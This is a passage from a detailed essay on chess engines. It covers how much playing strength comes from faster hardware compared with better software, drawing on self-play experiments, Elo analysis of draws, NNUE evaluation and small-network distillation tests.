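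The loss occurs because alpha-beta saves work by using results from moves it has already searched. In the earlier example, the search could abandon White's move B after one reply because it had already found that move A guaranteed White 3. If a second processor starts on B before the first has finished A, that result isn't available yet, so the second processor evaluates replies that a single processor would have skipped. Stockfish's threads search the same position and share results through a common table, but they still duplicate some work. Regan sees a hint of the same difficulty in complexity theory, where the results on large boards suggest that solving chess is relatively hard to divide among processors.

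The loss shrinks when the engine has more to search. *Useful data* shows that in the longest games Stockfish's developers tested, a copy running on 64 threads needed about twice as many nodes to match a single-threaded copy, so about half of its work was useful. They extrapolate that this share could reach 80% or more on over 300 threads in championship games, which run much longer on much faster machines.

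Doubling the number of threads can also fail to double the computing power. In *Elo gain by core doubling*, a 2020 forum discussion, a tester called fastgm reported results from 3,000 games for each doubling of Stockfish 11's threads. Going from one thread to two added 91 Elo points, going from 32 to 64 added 47, and going from 64 to 128 added only 14. But the last step didn't double the computing power. When fastgm ran 128 separate copies of the engine instead of 64, total nodes per second rose by only about 50%, even though the copies didn't need to coordinate.

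### What the flattening means

In every ladder, the Elo gains get smaller at higher speeds, but much of this comes from draws, which shrink the rating differences between strong engines. In a discussion called *Elo points gain from doubling time*, the programmer H. G. Muller made the more general point that if games between strong players follow a different pattern from games between weak ones, the same number of Elo points doesn't mean the same thing for both.

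A simple check is to leave out the draws and calculate the lead from the remaining games. Houdini's gain from doubling then falls from 416 points at the bottom of the ladder to 247 at the top, a drop of about 40%, compared with 74% in ordinary Elo. Fritz 6's lead falls by 37%, compared with half in ordinary Elo, between its highest value (7 plies against 6) and its lowest (12 against 11). So draws explain only part of the decline. But this check can exaggerate the value of speed, because an engine that wins three games, loses one and draws a thousand gets the same lead as one that wins 75 and loses 25.

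Tests work better when they start from positions where draws are less likely, so testers choose openings that give one side a clear advantage. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, swapping colours, so a stronger engine can win with the better side and draw with the worse one. The Stockfish developers also score each pair of games as a unit and ignore pairs that end level. They call this measure normalized game pair Elo and find that it hardly depends on the choice of openings, though its points are not the same size as ordinary Elo points.

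They used both kinds of opening in time-odds matches, in which one side gets a fixed multiple of the other's thinking time. Stockfish 14 played the newer Stockfish 17, which had 10 seconds per game in the first set of matches and 60 in the second. The table, calculated from the results in *Useful data*, shows how many points Stockfish 14 gained each time its thinking time doubled.

| Stockfish 14's time per game | Elo, balanced openings | Elo, unbalanced openings | Pair Elo, balanced | Pair Elo, unbalanced |
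|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 seconds (average of two doublings) | 49 | 62 | 66 | 72 |
| 40 to 80 seconds | 26 | 59 | 61 | 57 |
| 60 to 240 seconds (average of two doublings) | 26 | 38 | 52 | 61 |
| 240 to 480 seconds | 12 | 42 | 53 | 48 |

In ordinary Elo with balanced openings, the value of a doubling falls by three quarters from the top row of the table to the bottom. In pair Elo, it falls by a fifth to a third. Draws therefore account for most of the apparent drop, though a moderate decline remains on every measure. In the longest match, 92% of the pairs from balanced openings ended level, compared with 49% from unbalanced ones.

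The last row also shows that Stockfish 14 was not already playing perfectly, since extra time gained it 42 points from the unbalanced openings. From balanced positions, it played well enough that it rarely lost even without the extra time, and more speed can't turn a drawn position into a win unless the opponent makes a mistake. The flat curve is therefore a good guide to the results of normal chess games, but it is misleading as a measure of how much extra speed improves an engine's moves.

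Other evidence suggests that better engines gain less from speed. When Stockfish releases played 5-second games from unbalanced openings, a 20% difference in time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 and about 25 to Stockfish 15, with an error of several points on each figure.

Even so, the forum member Jouni Uski was struck that Houdini still gained more than 70 points per doubling, as engines had 20 years earlier, when they were 1,000 points weaker. One reason is that a doubling now adds more depth. Belle had a branching factor of 5.5, so a doubling added 0.4 plies. The Stockfish developers report a factor of 1.5 for Stockfish 15.1 in deep searches, so a doubling adds 1.7 plies. Each of those plies adds far less strength than one of Belle's did, partly because Stockfish skips most of the moves.

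Self-play may distort the numbers in the opposite direction, making speed look more valuable than it is. Two copies of an engine share misjudgements, so neither can exploit the other's, and the faster copy sees nearly everything the slower one sees and more. A different opponent might exploit weaknesses that deeper search doesn't fix.

The early evidence gives little sign that self-play greatly inflates the gains from speed, since Newborn's rule came from tournaments against varied opponents and Belle's self-play roughly agreed with it. The modern evidence is harder to interpret. In the developers' older test, Stockfish gained 218 points against a copy of itself when given eight times as much time. The same increase gained Stockfish 14 only 64 points against Stockfish 17 from balanced openings, and 118 from unbalanced ones. Inflation from self-play could explain the difference, but Stockfish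 14 is also much stronger than the early versions and so has less to gain. On a March 2026 rating list that includes rival engines, Stockfish 18 gained just 10 points when its processor cores doubled from two to four, but about nine in ten of its games were draws. To isolate the effect of self-play, a tester would have to run one engine at normal and double speed, from unbalanced openings, against both a copy of itself and a varied field.

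## How much of the rating gain came from faster computers

In self-play, experimenters can change an engine's speed and nothing else. In the history of computer chess, programs and computers improved together, so it is harder to tell how much each contributed to the rating gain.

### The rating record

Alex Bernstein's program, which ran on an IBM mainframe in 1957, was the first to play complete games on a computer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts it at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner, though that figure comes from a chart with no stated source. By 1980, when Belle became world computer champion, the best programs played at around 2,000, according to Grace. Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988. In May 1997 its successor, Deep Blue, beat Kasparov 3½–2½ over six games. Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 chips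 built only for chess, and examined about 200 million positions a second.

AI Impacts dates superhuman play to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, a higher rating than any human has achieved (Magnus Carlsen's record is 2,882). It doesn't use Deep Blue's win over Kasparov because one short match doesn't prove that Deep Blue deserved the higher rating. Computers therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman, or 40 if Deep Blue's match counts.

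The top rating on the Swedish list had risen to 3,558 by July 2020. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates the newest version of Stockfish, Stockfish 19, to 5 September 2026. Stockfish's developers report a gain of up to 44 points over Stockfish 18. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, a weekly update from volunteer testers (Banks, 2026), Stockfish 18 led one list with 3,829 points and came second on another with 4,093, eight points behind an engine called Reckless. Both lists shuffle the starting positions but use different rules. The same engine's ratings differ by 264 points, so neither rating can simply be added to the end of the Swedish record.

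Progress was steady for most of this time. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the best rating on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. It found no jump equal to ten years of normal progress, and the most notable, in 2008, was equal to four. Grace puts the average gain at about 50 points a year over four decades.

### Why the record cannot divide the credit

The Swedish ratings alone don't show how much of their 2008 jump came from faster computers and how much from a better program. That year the Swedish testers moved from a 1.2 GHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one with four cores, and from a 32-bit to a 64-bit operating system. At the same time, a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place on their list.

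Two other lists kept their hardware the same and still recorded a large jump when the new Rybka appeared, so part of the Swedish jump came from software. The new computers raised the average program's rating on the Swedish list by 120 points, and Grace notes that the Swedish jump exceeded those on the other lists by about the same amount. No such comparison exists for most of the record.

Grace attributes about half of the long-run rating gain to hardware, though the estimates behind that figure are very noisy. Levy and Newborn argued that each extra ply from faster hardware was worth 200 points, because the best programs had gained 200 points for each ply that hardware added between 1978 and 1989. This argument credits hardware with the whole gain, and Grace points out that it would mean programmers achieved almost nothing in eleven years.

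### A regression on search speed

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, took a statistical approach. They collected ratings and search speeds for programs from 1957 to 2019 and fitted a straight line to the 31 that they could use:

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)

A program that searches ten times as fast is expected to have a rating 242 points higher, or 73 points for each doubling of speed. Differences in speed account for 88% of the variation in ratings. The researchers attribute the other 12% to everything else, including better algorithms.

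The 73 points are believable, since they lie within the range that self-play experiments have found. The 88% is much less informative. Search speeds in the data grew by an average of 38% a year, which at 242 points per tenfold increase comes to 34 points a year, out of a total gain of about 38. But anything else that rose steadily from 1957 to 2019 would also have fitted the ratings well, and the skill of chess programmers probably did. An equation that includes only speed would then attribute the gains from both to speed.

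Thompson and colleagues were aware of this danger. In a supplement, they compared changes in speed with changes in rating, which removes a shared trend. The estimated gain from a tenfold increase in speed fell to 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and speed accounted for only 3% of the variation. They regard this as a strict test, because programmers may need years to make full use of a new computer. That defence is reasonable, and they have good experimental evidence that speed causes better play, but those experiments don't show how much of the historical gain speed caused. In their conclusion, they describe the contribution of computing power as implicitly including the changes in algorithms needed to exploit it.

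The equation also fails badly when someone runs a modern program on an old computer. Stockfish 8 examines about 127,000 positions a second on a desktop processor from 1999, according to benchmarks in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. The equation gives a program of that speed a rating of about 2,310. At three minutes per move, a normal tournament pace, Stockfish 8 would examine 23 million positions before each move. The same post rates it at 3,302 with only 17.5 million. The equation's rating is therefore about 1,000 points too low, because it is the rating of a typical program from the time when that speed was normal.

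### Swapping programs and computers

A better method is to run each program on both computers. Hippke suggested this four-way test in the discussion of *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. The ratings below are invented:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old engine | 2,400 | 2,800 |
| New engine | 3,000 | 3,600 |

The total gain is 1,200 points. The new computer adds 600 of them if the engine changes first and 400 if the computer changes first, and the new engine adds the rest. Hardware's share is therefore half or a third, depending on the order, and neither order is more correct. The share would be the same in both orders only if the new computer raised both engines' ratings by the same amount.

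Christiano's two matches address the same problem in terms of computing power. His post divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The match on the old computer measures only better software, because it uses the kind of computer the old engine was built for. It may understate how much programmers could have improved software for slow computers, since few people still try to write the best possible program for one. The match on the new computer also measures adaptation, because nobody designed the old engine to use so much computing power.

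Christiano offered up to $10,000 for a clean experiment, and suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer championship and the version of Stockfish that had recently won the main engine competition. On the old computer, Stockfish would have no more memory than programs had in 1995. It also couldn't use opening books or endgame tables that took more computing to make than anyone could afford in 1995.

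### New engines on old computers

For *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke ran about 10,000 games in which Stockfish 8 played slower copies of itself and a series of older engines. By matching the results to the speeds of old processors, Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level, 2,850, on a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to reach that level in 1997. Hippke estimated that better software was equivalent to ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The advantage was smaller on even older computers, which were too slow for any program to play well.

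In the 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke used Stockfish's measured speeds on old processors instead of a general measure of processor speed. This moved the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary engines on ordinary computers reached the same level in about 2006, so the lead was still about ten years. Hippke considered the new estimate closer to reality.

The new date, 1997, may be too late. In the follow-up's ladder, Stockfish 8 is rated 2,802 with 68,000 nodes per move and 2,977 with 137,000, so it needs roughly 80,000 to reach Kasparov's level. At three minutes per move, that is fewer than 500 nodes a second, and Hippke lists a 33 MHz 386 from 1989 at 1,000 nodes a second, which would be fast enough. The 1997 date fits the trend in computer speeds that Hippke assumed only if the engine spends about one second on each move.

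I wouldn't put much weight on 1989 either, since such an old computer might not have had enough memory. The ladder also comes mostly from self-play, and a rating of 2,850 on a list of computers doesn't necessarily mean the same as 2,850 among humans. But unless these problems are very large, a good program from 2016 running on a 1990s home computer could have challenged the world champion.

The comparison with Deep Blue is more extreme. At 200 million positions a second, Deep Blue examined about 36 billion in three minutes, roughly 450,000 times as many as Stockfish 8 needs for a rating of 2,850. This ratio is only a rough compute multiplier, because Stockfish does different work at each position, Deep Blue lost some efficiency by dividing its search among hundreds of chips, and six games are too few to establish its exact strength. Even if correcting for these problems reduced the multiplier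 by a factor of 100, it would still be in the thousands.

Rebel, one of the strongest programs for home computers in the 1990s, is a fairer comparison. Hippke quotes a rating of 2,415 for Rebel 6 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Stockfish 8 examines 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium, or 1.1 million in three minutes, which corresponds to a rating of about 3,200 on the ladder. Replacing the program while keeping the old computer therefore adds nearly 800 points. Stockfish 13 on modern hardware is rated 3,544, about 1,130 points above Rebel 6. When the program is replaced before the computer, software accounts for at least 70% of that gain. The ratings come from different lists, so the true share could easily be 10 or 20 percentage points higher or lower.

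### Old engines on new computers

Albert Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran the opposite experiment after two strong players, one of them a grandmaster, claimed that engines had not improved in ten years except through faster hardware. He ran Komodo 8 on a smartphone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine from 2006, on a fast desktop computer. Komodo took about 50 times as long to search 20 plies on the phone as on the desktop, but it still won the match 5–1, with four wins and two draws. Silver's is the first-hand account of the match that Regan cites.

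Albert Silver had to enter every move by hand, so the match had only six games. On the rating list he used, Komodo 8 was about 460 points ahead of Deep Shredder 10. At 70 points per doubling, Shredder's 50-fold speed advantage should have cut that lead by about 395 points, and Komodo should have scored around 3.6 out of 6. It scored 5, but a difference of 1.4 points in six games could easily be luck. The speed ratio is also uncertain because Silver measured it with Komodo, and one reader asked whether a program from 2006 would make efficient use of a processor from 2014. The article also ended with an advertisement for Komodo, which its publisher sold. Still, the match is good evidence against the claim that prompted it.

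Hippke took up Christiano's request in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. The 1995 version of Fritz was incompatible with modern testing software, so Hippke used Rebel 6. With equal time on the same modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. Under the Elo formula, a player 1,130 points weaker should draw about one game in 330, so the gap was probably at least that large. Because Rebel never scored, the games could not show how much more computing it would need to equal Stockfish. Finding out required a much longer experiment, which Hippke could not run because he did not have a powerful computer with him.

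Hippke compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to match the newer one. Over the same period, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Stockfish 3 gained 189 rating points when it had eight times as much computing. Stockfish 13 was 379 points ahead of Stockfish 3 on a list that includes other engines, and 631 ahead in the developers' own tests. Hippke concluded from these figures that hardware explained 30 to 50% of the progress and software 50 to 70%.

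This seems to overstate hardware's share. Both gaps compare the two versions on equal hardware, so they measure only the gain from software, and the gain from the faster computer has to be added to get the total. Hardware's share is then 189 out of 568, or 33%, using the independent list, and 23% using the developers' tests. Counting doublings of computing speed gives a similar answer without any rating list. The new software was worth five doublings and the new processors provided three, so hardware contributed three of the eight, or 38%.

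Hippke played only fast games, of 30 seconds or less, and expected the result to hold for longer ones. Stockfish 13 also evaluates positions with a neural network, and training it took far more computing than the developers of Stockfish 3 had. Christiano wanted to separate such gains from those due to human ingenuity.

A year before Christiano's post, Roman Zhukov reported a 100-game match in the forum thread *Stockfish 11 at 120k nodes per move* (2020). Fruit 2.1, a strong engine from 2005, played a version of Stockfish from April 2020, just before Stockfish gained its neural network. Both ran on one core of the same processor. Fruit averaged 157 seconds per move and Stockfish about a seventh of a second, so Fruit had roughly 1,100 times as much time. Stockfish won 52 games, drew 37 and lost 11, a lead of 151 Elo. The margin of error is about 60 points either way, so chance can't explain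 the result.

Stockfish examined 187,000 nodes per move in these games, about as many as a computer searching 1,000 nodes a second would examine in three minutes. Zhukov notes that a leading program on a 1975 mainframe searched about 700 nodes a second. Fruit's rating was a little over 2,800, so Stockfish was playing at about 2,950 or higher. On Hippke's ladder, Stockfish 8 is rated about 3,000 with that many nodes. The two experiments used different versions of Stockfish and different methods, so their agreement makes the ladder more believable.

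Stockfish's developers give a more recent figure. They say that version 17 can analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality. These comparisons can be put on a common scale by working out how often software progress was worth a doubling of speed:

| Older engine | Newer engine | Compute multiplier | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit 2.1 (2005) | Stockfish (April 2020) | more than 1,100 | less than 18 months |
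| Deep Shredder 10 (2006) | Komodo 8 (2014) | more than 50 | less than 17 months |
| Stockfish 3 (2013) | Stockfish 13 (2021) | about 32 | 19 months |
| Stockfish 14 (2021) | Stockfish 17 (2024) | at least 6 | at most 15 months |

The Komodo figure assumes that the stronger side won the six-game match and that Shredder got the full benefit of the desktop. If those assumptions hold, the rates are surprisingly similar. Judging by Hippke's eightfold figure, desktop processors took about 32 months to double in speed between 2013 and 2021, so in those years programmers were improving engines faster than manufacturers were improving computers.

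### Crafty and the earlier years

Earlier, hardware may have mattered more. In *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, VandeWettering (2014) describes a test in which Hyatt ran the 1995 version of his program Crafty and its best 2010 version on the same computer, and the newer one was 360 points stronger. Over the same period, computers had become about 1,000 times faster, which is ten doublings. Hyatt's experiments suggested that each doubling was worth about 80 points to Crafty, so hardware should have added about 800 points, or roughly two thirds of the combined gain.

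Hyatt didn't believe that Crafty had gained more than 1,100 points in 15 years, but he thought the ratio of hardware to software gains was about right. The software part of the estimate comes from a direct comparison, while the hardware part multiplies 80 points per doubling of speed by ten doublings. If each doubling adds less as engines get faster, 80 points may be too high for the later doublings and too low for the early ones.

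The choice of engine matters more. At 80 points per doubling, Crafty's 360-point gain equals 4.5 doublings, or one every 40 months, which is less than half the rate in the table above. Hyatt's result is a good estimate for Crafty, but by 2010 Crafty was well behind leading engines such as Rybka. That makes it a poor estimate for computer chess as a whole, because it understates what the best programmers had achieved. For this reason, Christiano asked for two engines that were each state of the art in their time.

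Hardware did improve faster in the earlier period, however. A thousandfold increase in 15 years is a doubling every 18 months, whereas desktop processors from 2013 to 2021 took 32 months to double in speed. So even if software had improved at a constant rate, hardware's share of the gain would have been larger in the 1990s and 2000s than in the 2010s.

### The match that is still missing

After seeing Hippke's first study, Christiano wrote that the main thing missing was a test of an old engine on new hardware. Nobody appears to have published a match in which a 1990s champion is given more computing until it matches a modern engine. Of the older engines tested, Rebel never scored a point, Stockfish 3 is too recent, and Fruit was still losing when Zhukov stopped at 1,100 to 1. Hippke's experiments provide better evidence on the reverse case, a new engine on old hardware, though they rely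 on a ladder of ratings rather than a direct match against the old champion.

In *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*, Leto (2025) later gave a version of Stockfish from the project's early years 120 times as much time as the 2025 version. But a single game can't establish how much extra time the old version would need to match the new one. A comment in the discussion suggested that extra time might add at most 400 points to an old engine. If that is right, the old version would never match the new one, however much time it had.

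### Whether better programs needed faster computers

Some chess programmers think that comparisons that swap engines and computers overstate software's contribution. In the forum discussion *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, Hyatt argued that many software improvements would not have worked on slower hardware. He was using methods that had required too much computation in 1995, and in 1995 he had used methods that had required far too much in 1968. In *The future of computer chess* (2025), Christopher Whittington made a similar argument about memory. He asked whether a table covering every endgame with 11 pieces would count as progress in software or hardware if programmers had to wait for enough memory to build it.

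Another participant, Thorsten Czub, proposed testing whether software had really improved by seeing if a modern program could beat the best ones from the early 1990s on their own 8-bit processors, with 64 kilobytes of program memory and 8 kilobytes of working memory. Another user, syzygy, objected that by this standard there had been no software progress since Alan Turing in 1948 either, because the programmers of the 1980s had an unfair advantage over him.

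How much of the rating gain came from faster computers depends on which old computer one chooses for the comparison. Modern engines weren't written to fit into a few kilobytes of memory, and nobody knows how well their ideas would work there. Memory is much less of a problem on a computer from 2005. Stockfish's programmers may have learned from bigger computers, but the finished program won Zhukov's match against Fruit with only 8 megabytes for its table of positions, while Fruit had 256.

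Modern engines are also less adapted to fast computers than one might expect. As syzygy pointed out in the earlier discussion, faster hardware let programmers tune their engines on extremely short games, which made the engines well suited to normal games on computers from 20 years before. Stockfish's developers do much of their testing with less search per move than a home computer from 1995 could have provided in a tournament game. In a 10-second test game at a million nodes a second, Stockfish examines roughly a quarter of a million nodes per move. On a 75 MHz Pentium, it would examine 1.1 million in a three-minute tournament move.

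They do depend on modern computers for the number of games. A programmer in 1995 could have run one of those test games but not the tens of thousands needed to detect an improvement of a few points. Training the newest networks would have been even further out of reach, since Stockfish's developers used hundreds of billions of positions for version 19, each scored by another strong engine. Swapping engines and computers counts the result of all this work as better software. That correctly describes how the engine plays, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement programmers could have found without fast computers.

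## Experiments that change only the evaluation

An old chess program and a new one usually differ in both search and evaluation, so a match between them doesn't isolate the effect of either. To measure the effect of better evaluation, an experimenter has to keep the search the same and replace only the evaluation. Repeating the match with more search on both sides then shows whether the advantage remains as search increases.

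The results are easy to misread because an advantage can shrink in Elo while staying constant in computing power. If a new evaluation instantly returned the value the old one would give after three plies of search, then with plain minimax, a 5-ply search using the new evaluation would pick the same move as an 8-ply search using the old one, and a 9-ply search would match a 12-ply one. The new evaluation would always be three plies ahead, so its compute multiplier would stay at the cube of the branching factor. But three extra plies add fewer Elo points as the search gets deeper. In Heinz's matches with Fritz 6, the steps from 5 plies to 8 add up to 465 points, and the steps from 9 to 12 add up to 297.

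If a better evaluation amounts to a fixed head start in search, its Elo lead should shrink as both sides search deeper. If the lead holds steady instead, the side with the weaker evaluation needs a growing multiple of the other side's computing to catch up.

### Hand-written knowledge

HiTech, a chess machine built at Carnegie Mellon University in 1985, had special hardware that could evaluate 120,000 positions a second, according to the *Hitech* page of the ICGA, which organises computer chess tournaments. In 1990, Berliner, Goetsch, Campbell and Ebeling used it to compare chess knowledge with search depth. They ran HiTech and Lotech, a variant with less chess knowledge, at every depth from 4 to 9 plies. Each of the twelve versions played 16 games against each of the others, 1,056 games in all.

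If the earlier averages of 195 points per ply for HiTech and 232 for Lotech hold across the whole range, Lotech closed the gap by 37 points with each ply, or about 185 points between depth 4 and depth 9. A head start would produce this narrowing, because HiTech was already further along a flattening curve and had less to gain from searching deeper.

Berliner and colleagues nevertheless favored knowledge over search depth. Regan quotes their conclusion that a large enough knowledge gap "cannot be overcome by small increments in searching depth". The two findings are compatible, because the gap could shrink slowly as both programs searched deeper and still be far too large for the next computer to close. At 232 points per ply, Lotech would need two extra plies to make up a gap of 450 points. With a branching factor like Belle's 5.5, searching two plies deeper in the same time requires a computer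 about 30 times faster.

The size of the narrowing, 185 points, is very uncertain because it depends on four ratings, each with a margin of error of at least 50 points either way by Heinz's formula. Heinz's objection that the early matches were too short is a little overstated for these ratings, since each version played 176 games in total.

Matches at fixed depth also ignore the time it takes to compute the knowledge in an evaluation. Regan explains that each new term slows the evaluation down, and that designers limited the slowdown by calculating terms in parallel and keeping the formula a simple sum. Schaeffer (1984) played programs with different amounts of knowledge against one another and asked whether a program could have too much. The loss of speed alone makes this possible, since by Newborn's rule of 100 points per doubling of speed, a term that halved a program's speed had to improve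 its judgement by more than 100 points to be worth including.

In *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) studied the trade-off between search and knowledge in chess, Othello and checkers. They used a measure they called the "noisy oracle" (in computer science, an oracle is an imaginary source of correct answers). They concluded that the apparently constant gain from each extra ply in chess was misleading and came from peculiarities of chess and chess programs.

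A companion paper by Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, describes a puzzling difference between chess and other games. A chess program searching one ply deeper than its opponent scored roughly 80% at every depth anyone had tested, while in Othello and checkers the benefit of an extra ply fell as the search deepened. Results from their own chess program, The Turk, made the difference more puzzling, because in matches of 80 games its score with the extra ply rose from depth 6 onwards.

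Their explanation, as Heinz summarises it, was that chess programs made so many errors, and played such long games against themselves, that the program that searched deeper always had plenty of mistakes to exploit. If so, the value of extra search depends on how bad the evaluation is. Heinz was not convinced that the evidence would survive proper statistical testing. But the idea fits two other results: Lotech gained more per ply than HiTech, and extra time helped Stockfish 7 more than it helped the much stronger Stockfish 15.

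### How NNUE works

By 2020, Stockfish's hand-written evaluation had grown into a long sum. *Playing Chess with Limited Look Ahead* (Maesumi, 2020) lists its main terms: material, pawn structure, king safety, mobility, control of the centre, bonuses for pieces on good squares, and a penalty for wasting time. In August 2020, the developers added a neural network called NNUE (the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network"), a design first used in shogi, or Japanese chess.

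An ordinary neural network is too slow for this job. Maesumi's engine used one with three layers of 2,048 units each, running on a graphics card, and examined only 25,000 to 40,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examines millions on an ordinary processor. NNUE keeps most of that speed because of how it represents the board.

In the version that Stockfish adopted, the inputs are a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "my king is on g1 and there is an enemy knight on f4". Each fact combines one of 64 squares for the king, one of 64 squares for another piece and one of ten kinds of piece (five types in two colours), which makes 40,960 possible facts. The network keeps one such list from White's point of view and another from Black's. A position contains at most 30 pieces besides the kings, so at most 30 of the 40,960 facts on each list are true.

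Each fact has its own row of 256 numbers, which the network learned in training. The first layer adds up the rows for all the true facts, giving 256 totals for each side. When a knight moves, one fact on each list stops being true and another becomes true, so the program subtracts one row and adds another. If the move is a capture, it subtracts one more row. A move without a capture takes 512 additions and subtractions per side, while calculating the totals from scratch could take 7,680. But when a king moves, the program has to recalculate that side's totals from scratch, because every fact on that side's list includes its own king's square.

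The 512 totals then pass through two layers of only 32 units each and come out as a single number. This part takes about 17,000 multiplications, but on small whole numbers, which modern processors can multiply many at a time. This design suits alpha-beta search, which repeatedly makes one move, evaluates the result and takes the move back.

Stockfish's developers collected millions of positions, had an engine search each one to a moderate depth, and trained the network to predict the resulting score from the position alone. A good prediction contains some of what the search found, so the network has the kind of head start described above. It can also do better than a fixed head start, because patterns learned from millions of searches may help in positions where no single search of that depth would find the answer.

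Maesumi trained a network in the same way on 20 million positions that Stockfish had searched to 12 plies, and concluded that it had learned some look-ahead. The paper gives the network's average error as 0.85 pawns, but this is wrong because the mean squared error was converted into pawns without first taking the square root. The correct conversion gives a typical error of about 6.5 pawns, although much of this may come from hopeless positions, where the exact score hardly matters.

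In Maesumi's main test, the engine searched 500 positions to 5 plies, and in 83% of them its move was as good as the one Stockfish chose at 23 plies. The test can't show how much of the 18-ply difference the network made up, because many positions have several good moves and Maesumi didn't run the same 5-ply search with a hand-written evaluation.

### NNUE with more time

Stockfish's own matches isolate the effect of the evaluation. In short games, the version with NNUE led the version without it by 93 Elo, even though it was 0.83 doublings slower, according to Lichess's figures. A doubling of speed was worth about 131 points in the developers' 10-second test games, so the slowdown reduced NNUE's lead by roughly 109. If both versions had searched the same number of nodes, NNUE would have led by about 200 points. The slowdown therefore cancelled more than half of the gain from better evaluation.

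In the second match, twice the time and eight threads gave each engine the equivalent of about 11 times as much computing, and NNUE's lead fell only from 93 Elo to 89. If NNUE's advantage were equivalent to a fixed increase in speed, its lead should have shrunk much more, because extra speed adds far fewer points in longer games. Doubling the speed was worth 131 points in the shorter games, so NNUE's lead there was equivalent to a compute multiplier of 1.6. In the longer games, doubling the speed was worth 73 points, so the multiplier grew to 2.3.

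Draws also hide some of the advantage. If we leave them out, as in the earlier check on Houdini and Fritz, NNUE's lead is about 180 points in the short games and about 270 in the longer match. The two multipliers are rough, because the values per doubling come from a different version of Stockfish and the second match changed the number of threads as well as the time. But by every way of counting, more search did not eliminate the advantage of the better evaluation.

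One plausible reason is that some advantages in chess take more moves to pay off than any search can cover. If the enemy king is slightly exposed, the attack that exploits it may need 30 moves of preparation. Even a search several plies deeper ends long before the attack succeeds, so the engine can only account for the weakness through its evaluation. A search needs much less extra computing to reach the consequences of a tactical error than those of a positional error like this.

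For its first few years with NNUE, Stockfish kept its faster, hand-written formula for positions where one side was far ahead in material. The result was hardly in doubt in those positions, so a crude estimate was good enough. But even there, the faster evaluation was worth very little. When the developers deleted the formula in 2023, removing about a quarter of the program's code, they estimated the loss at only about 2 Elo and expected it to be even smaller in longer games.

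### A small network with more search

NNUE's two tests cover an elevenfold range of computing. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, September 2026) covers a much wider range. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style network from random weights in 2.5 days, on a machine with eight gaming graphics cards that cost $43.20 to rent for the run. The network has 6.32 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Braun then used distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a larger one, to make a network with 470,000 parameters. The small network was trained on positions and search results saved from the large network's self-play.

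Both networks guide a Monte Carlo tree search and propose moves as well as evaluating positions, so the comparison covers judgement more broadly than evaluation alone. Braun measured strength in 100-game matches against Stockfish 13, which searched a fixed number of nodes per move and whose rating came from a published calibration.

| Searches per move | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
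| None | 1,658 | not tested |
| 100 | 2,456 | not tested |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | not tested |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 2,697 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 2,873 |

The large network gained about 800 points from the first 100 searches per move and 137 from the last tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000. The small network gained 176 points from the same tenfold increase, but it had been 417 points behind at 10,000 searches. With 100,000 searches per move, it was still 241 points weaker than the large network with 10,000.

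At equal searches, the gap fell from 417 points to 378 as search increased. The weaker player gained slightly more from extra search, as Lotech did, but the change of 39 points has a margin of error of about 105, so the gap may have stayed the same or grown. The large network was also at a small disadvantage in the deepest test because, to save time, it explored 16 lines at once, compared with 4 for the small network. A search can't use the result of one line to choose the others it is exploring at the same time.

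The compute multiplier grew with the level of play. Both networks played Stockfish 13, which searched 20,000 nodes per move. The large network scored 67% using 1,000 searches per move, while the small network scored 49.5% with 10,000 and 73% with 100,000. If we interpolate between the ratings, the large network would need about 330 to 560 searches to match the small one's 10,000, and about 770 to 1,600 to match its 100,000. These are ranges because Braun rated the large network against two opponents at each setting. The multiplier was therefore around 20 to 30 at the lower level of play and 60 to 130 at the higher one.

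Comparing the networks at equal numbers of searches is unfair to the small network, however, because each of its searches takes less time. Braun tested two earlier small networks, each against the larger network that had taught it, both with equal searches and with extra searches for the small network to reflect its greater speed.

| Small network's parameters | Teacher's searches | Small network's searches | What is equal | Small network's deficit in Elo |
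|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 million | 25 | 25 | searches | 176 |
| 1.33 million | 25 | 58 | measured computing time | 38 |
| 1.33 million | 250 | 250 | searches | 258 |
| 474,000 | 64 | 64 | searches | 291 |
| 474,000 | 64 | 186 | measured computing time | 166 |
| 474,000 | 64 | 850 | arithmetic in the network | about 0 |

Given equal time, the small networks recovered a good part of the deficit but still lost. The 474,000-parameter network does about a thirteenth of its teacher's arithmetic for each position, and it matched the teacher when given 13 times as many searches. On a graphics card, it completed only 2.9 times as many searches as the teacher in the same time. Some of the work, such as keeping track of the search tree, takes as long whatever the size of the network, and graphics cards run some network shapes inefficiently. In one of Braun's speed tests, a network that did 23% less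 arithmetic than another processed 7% fewer positions per second.

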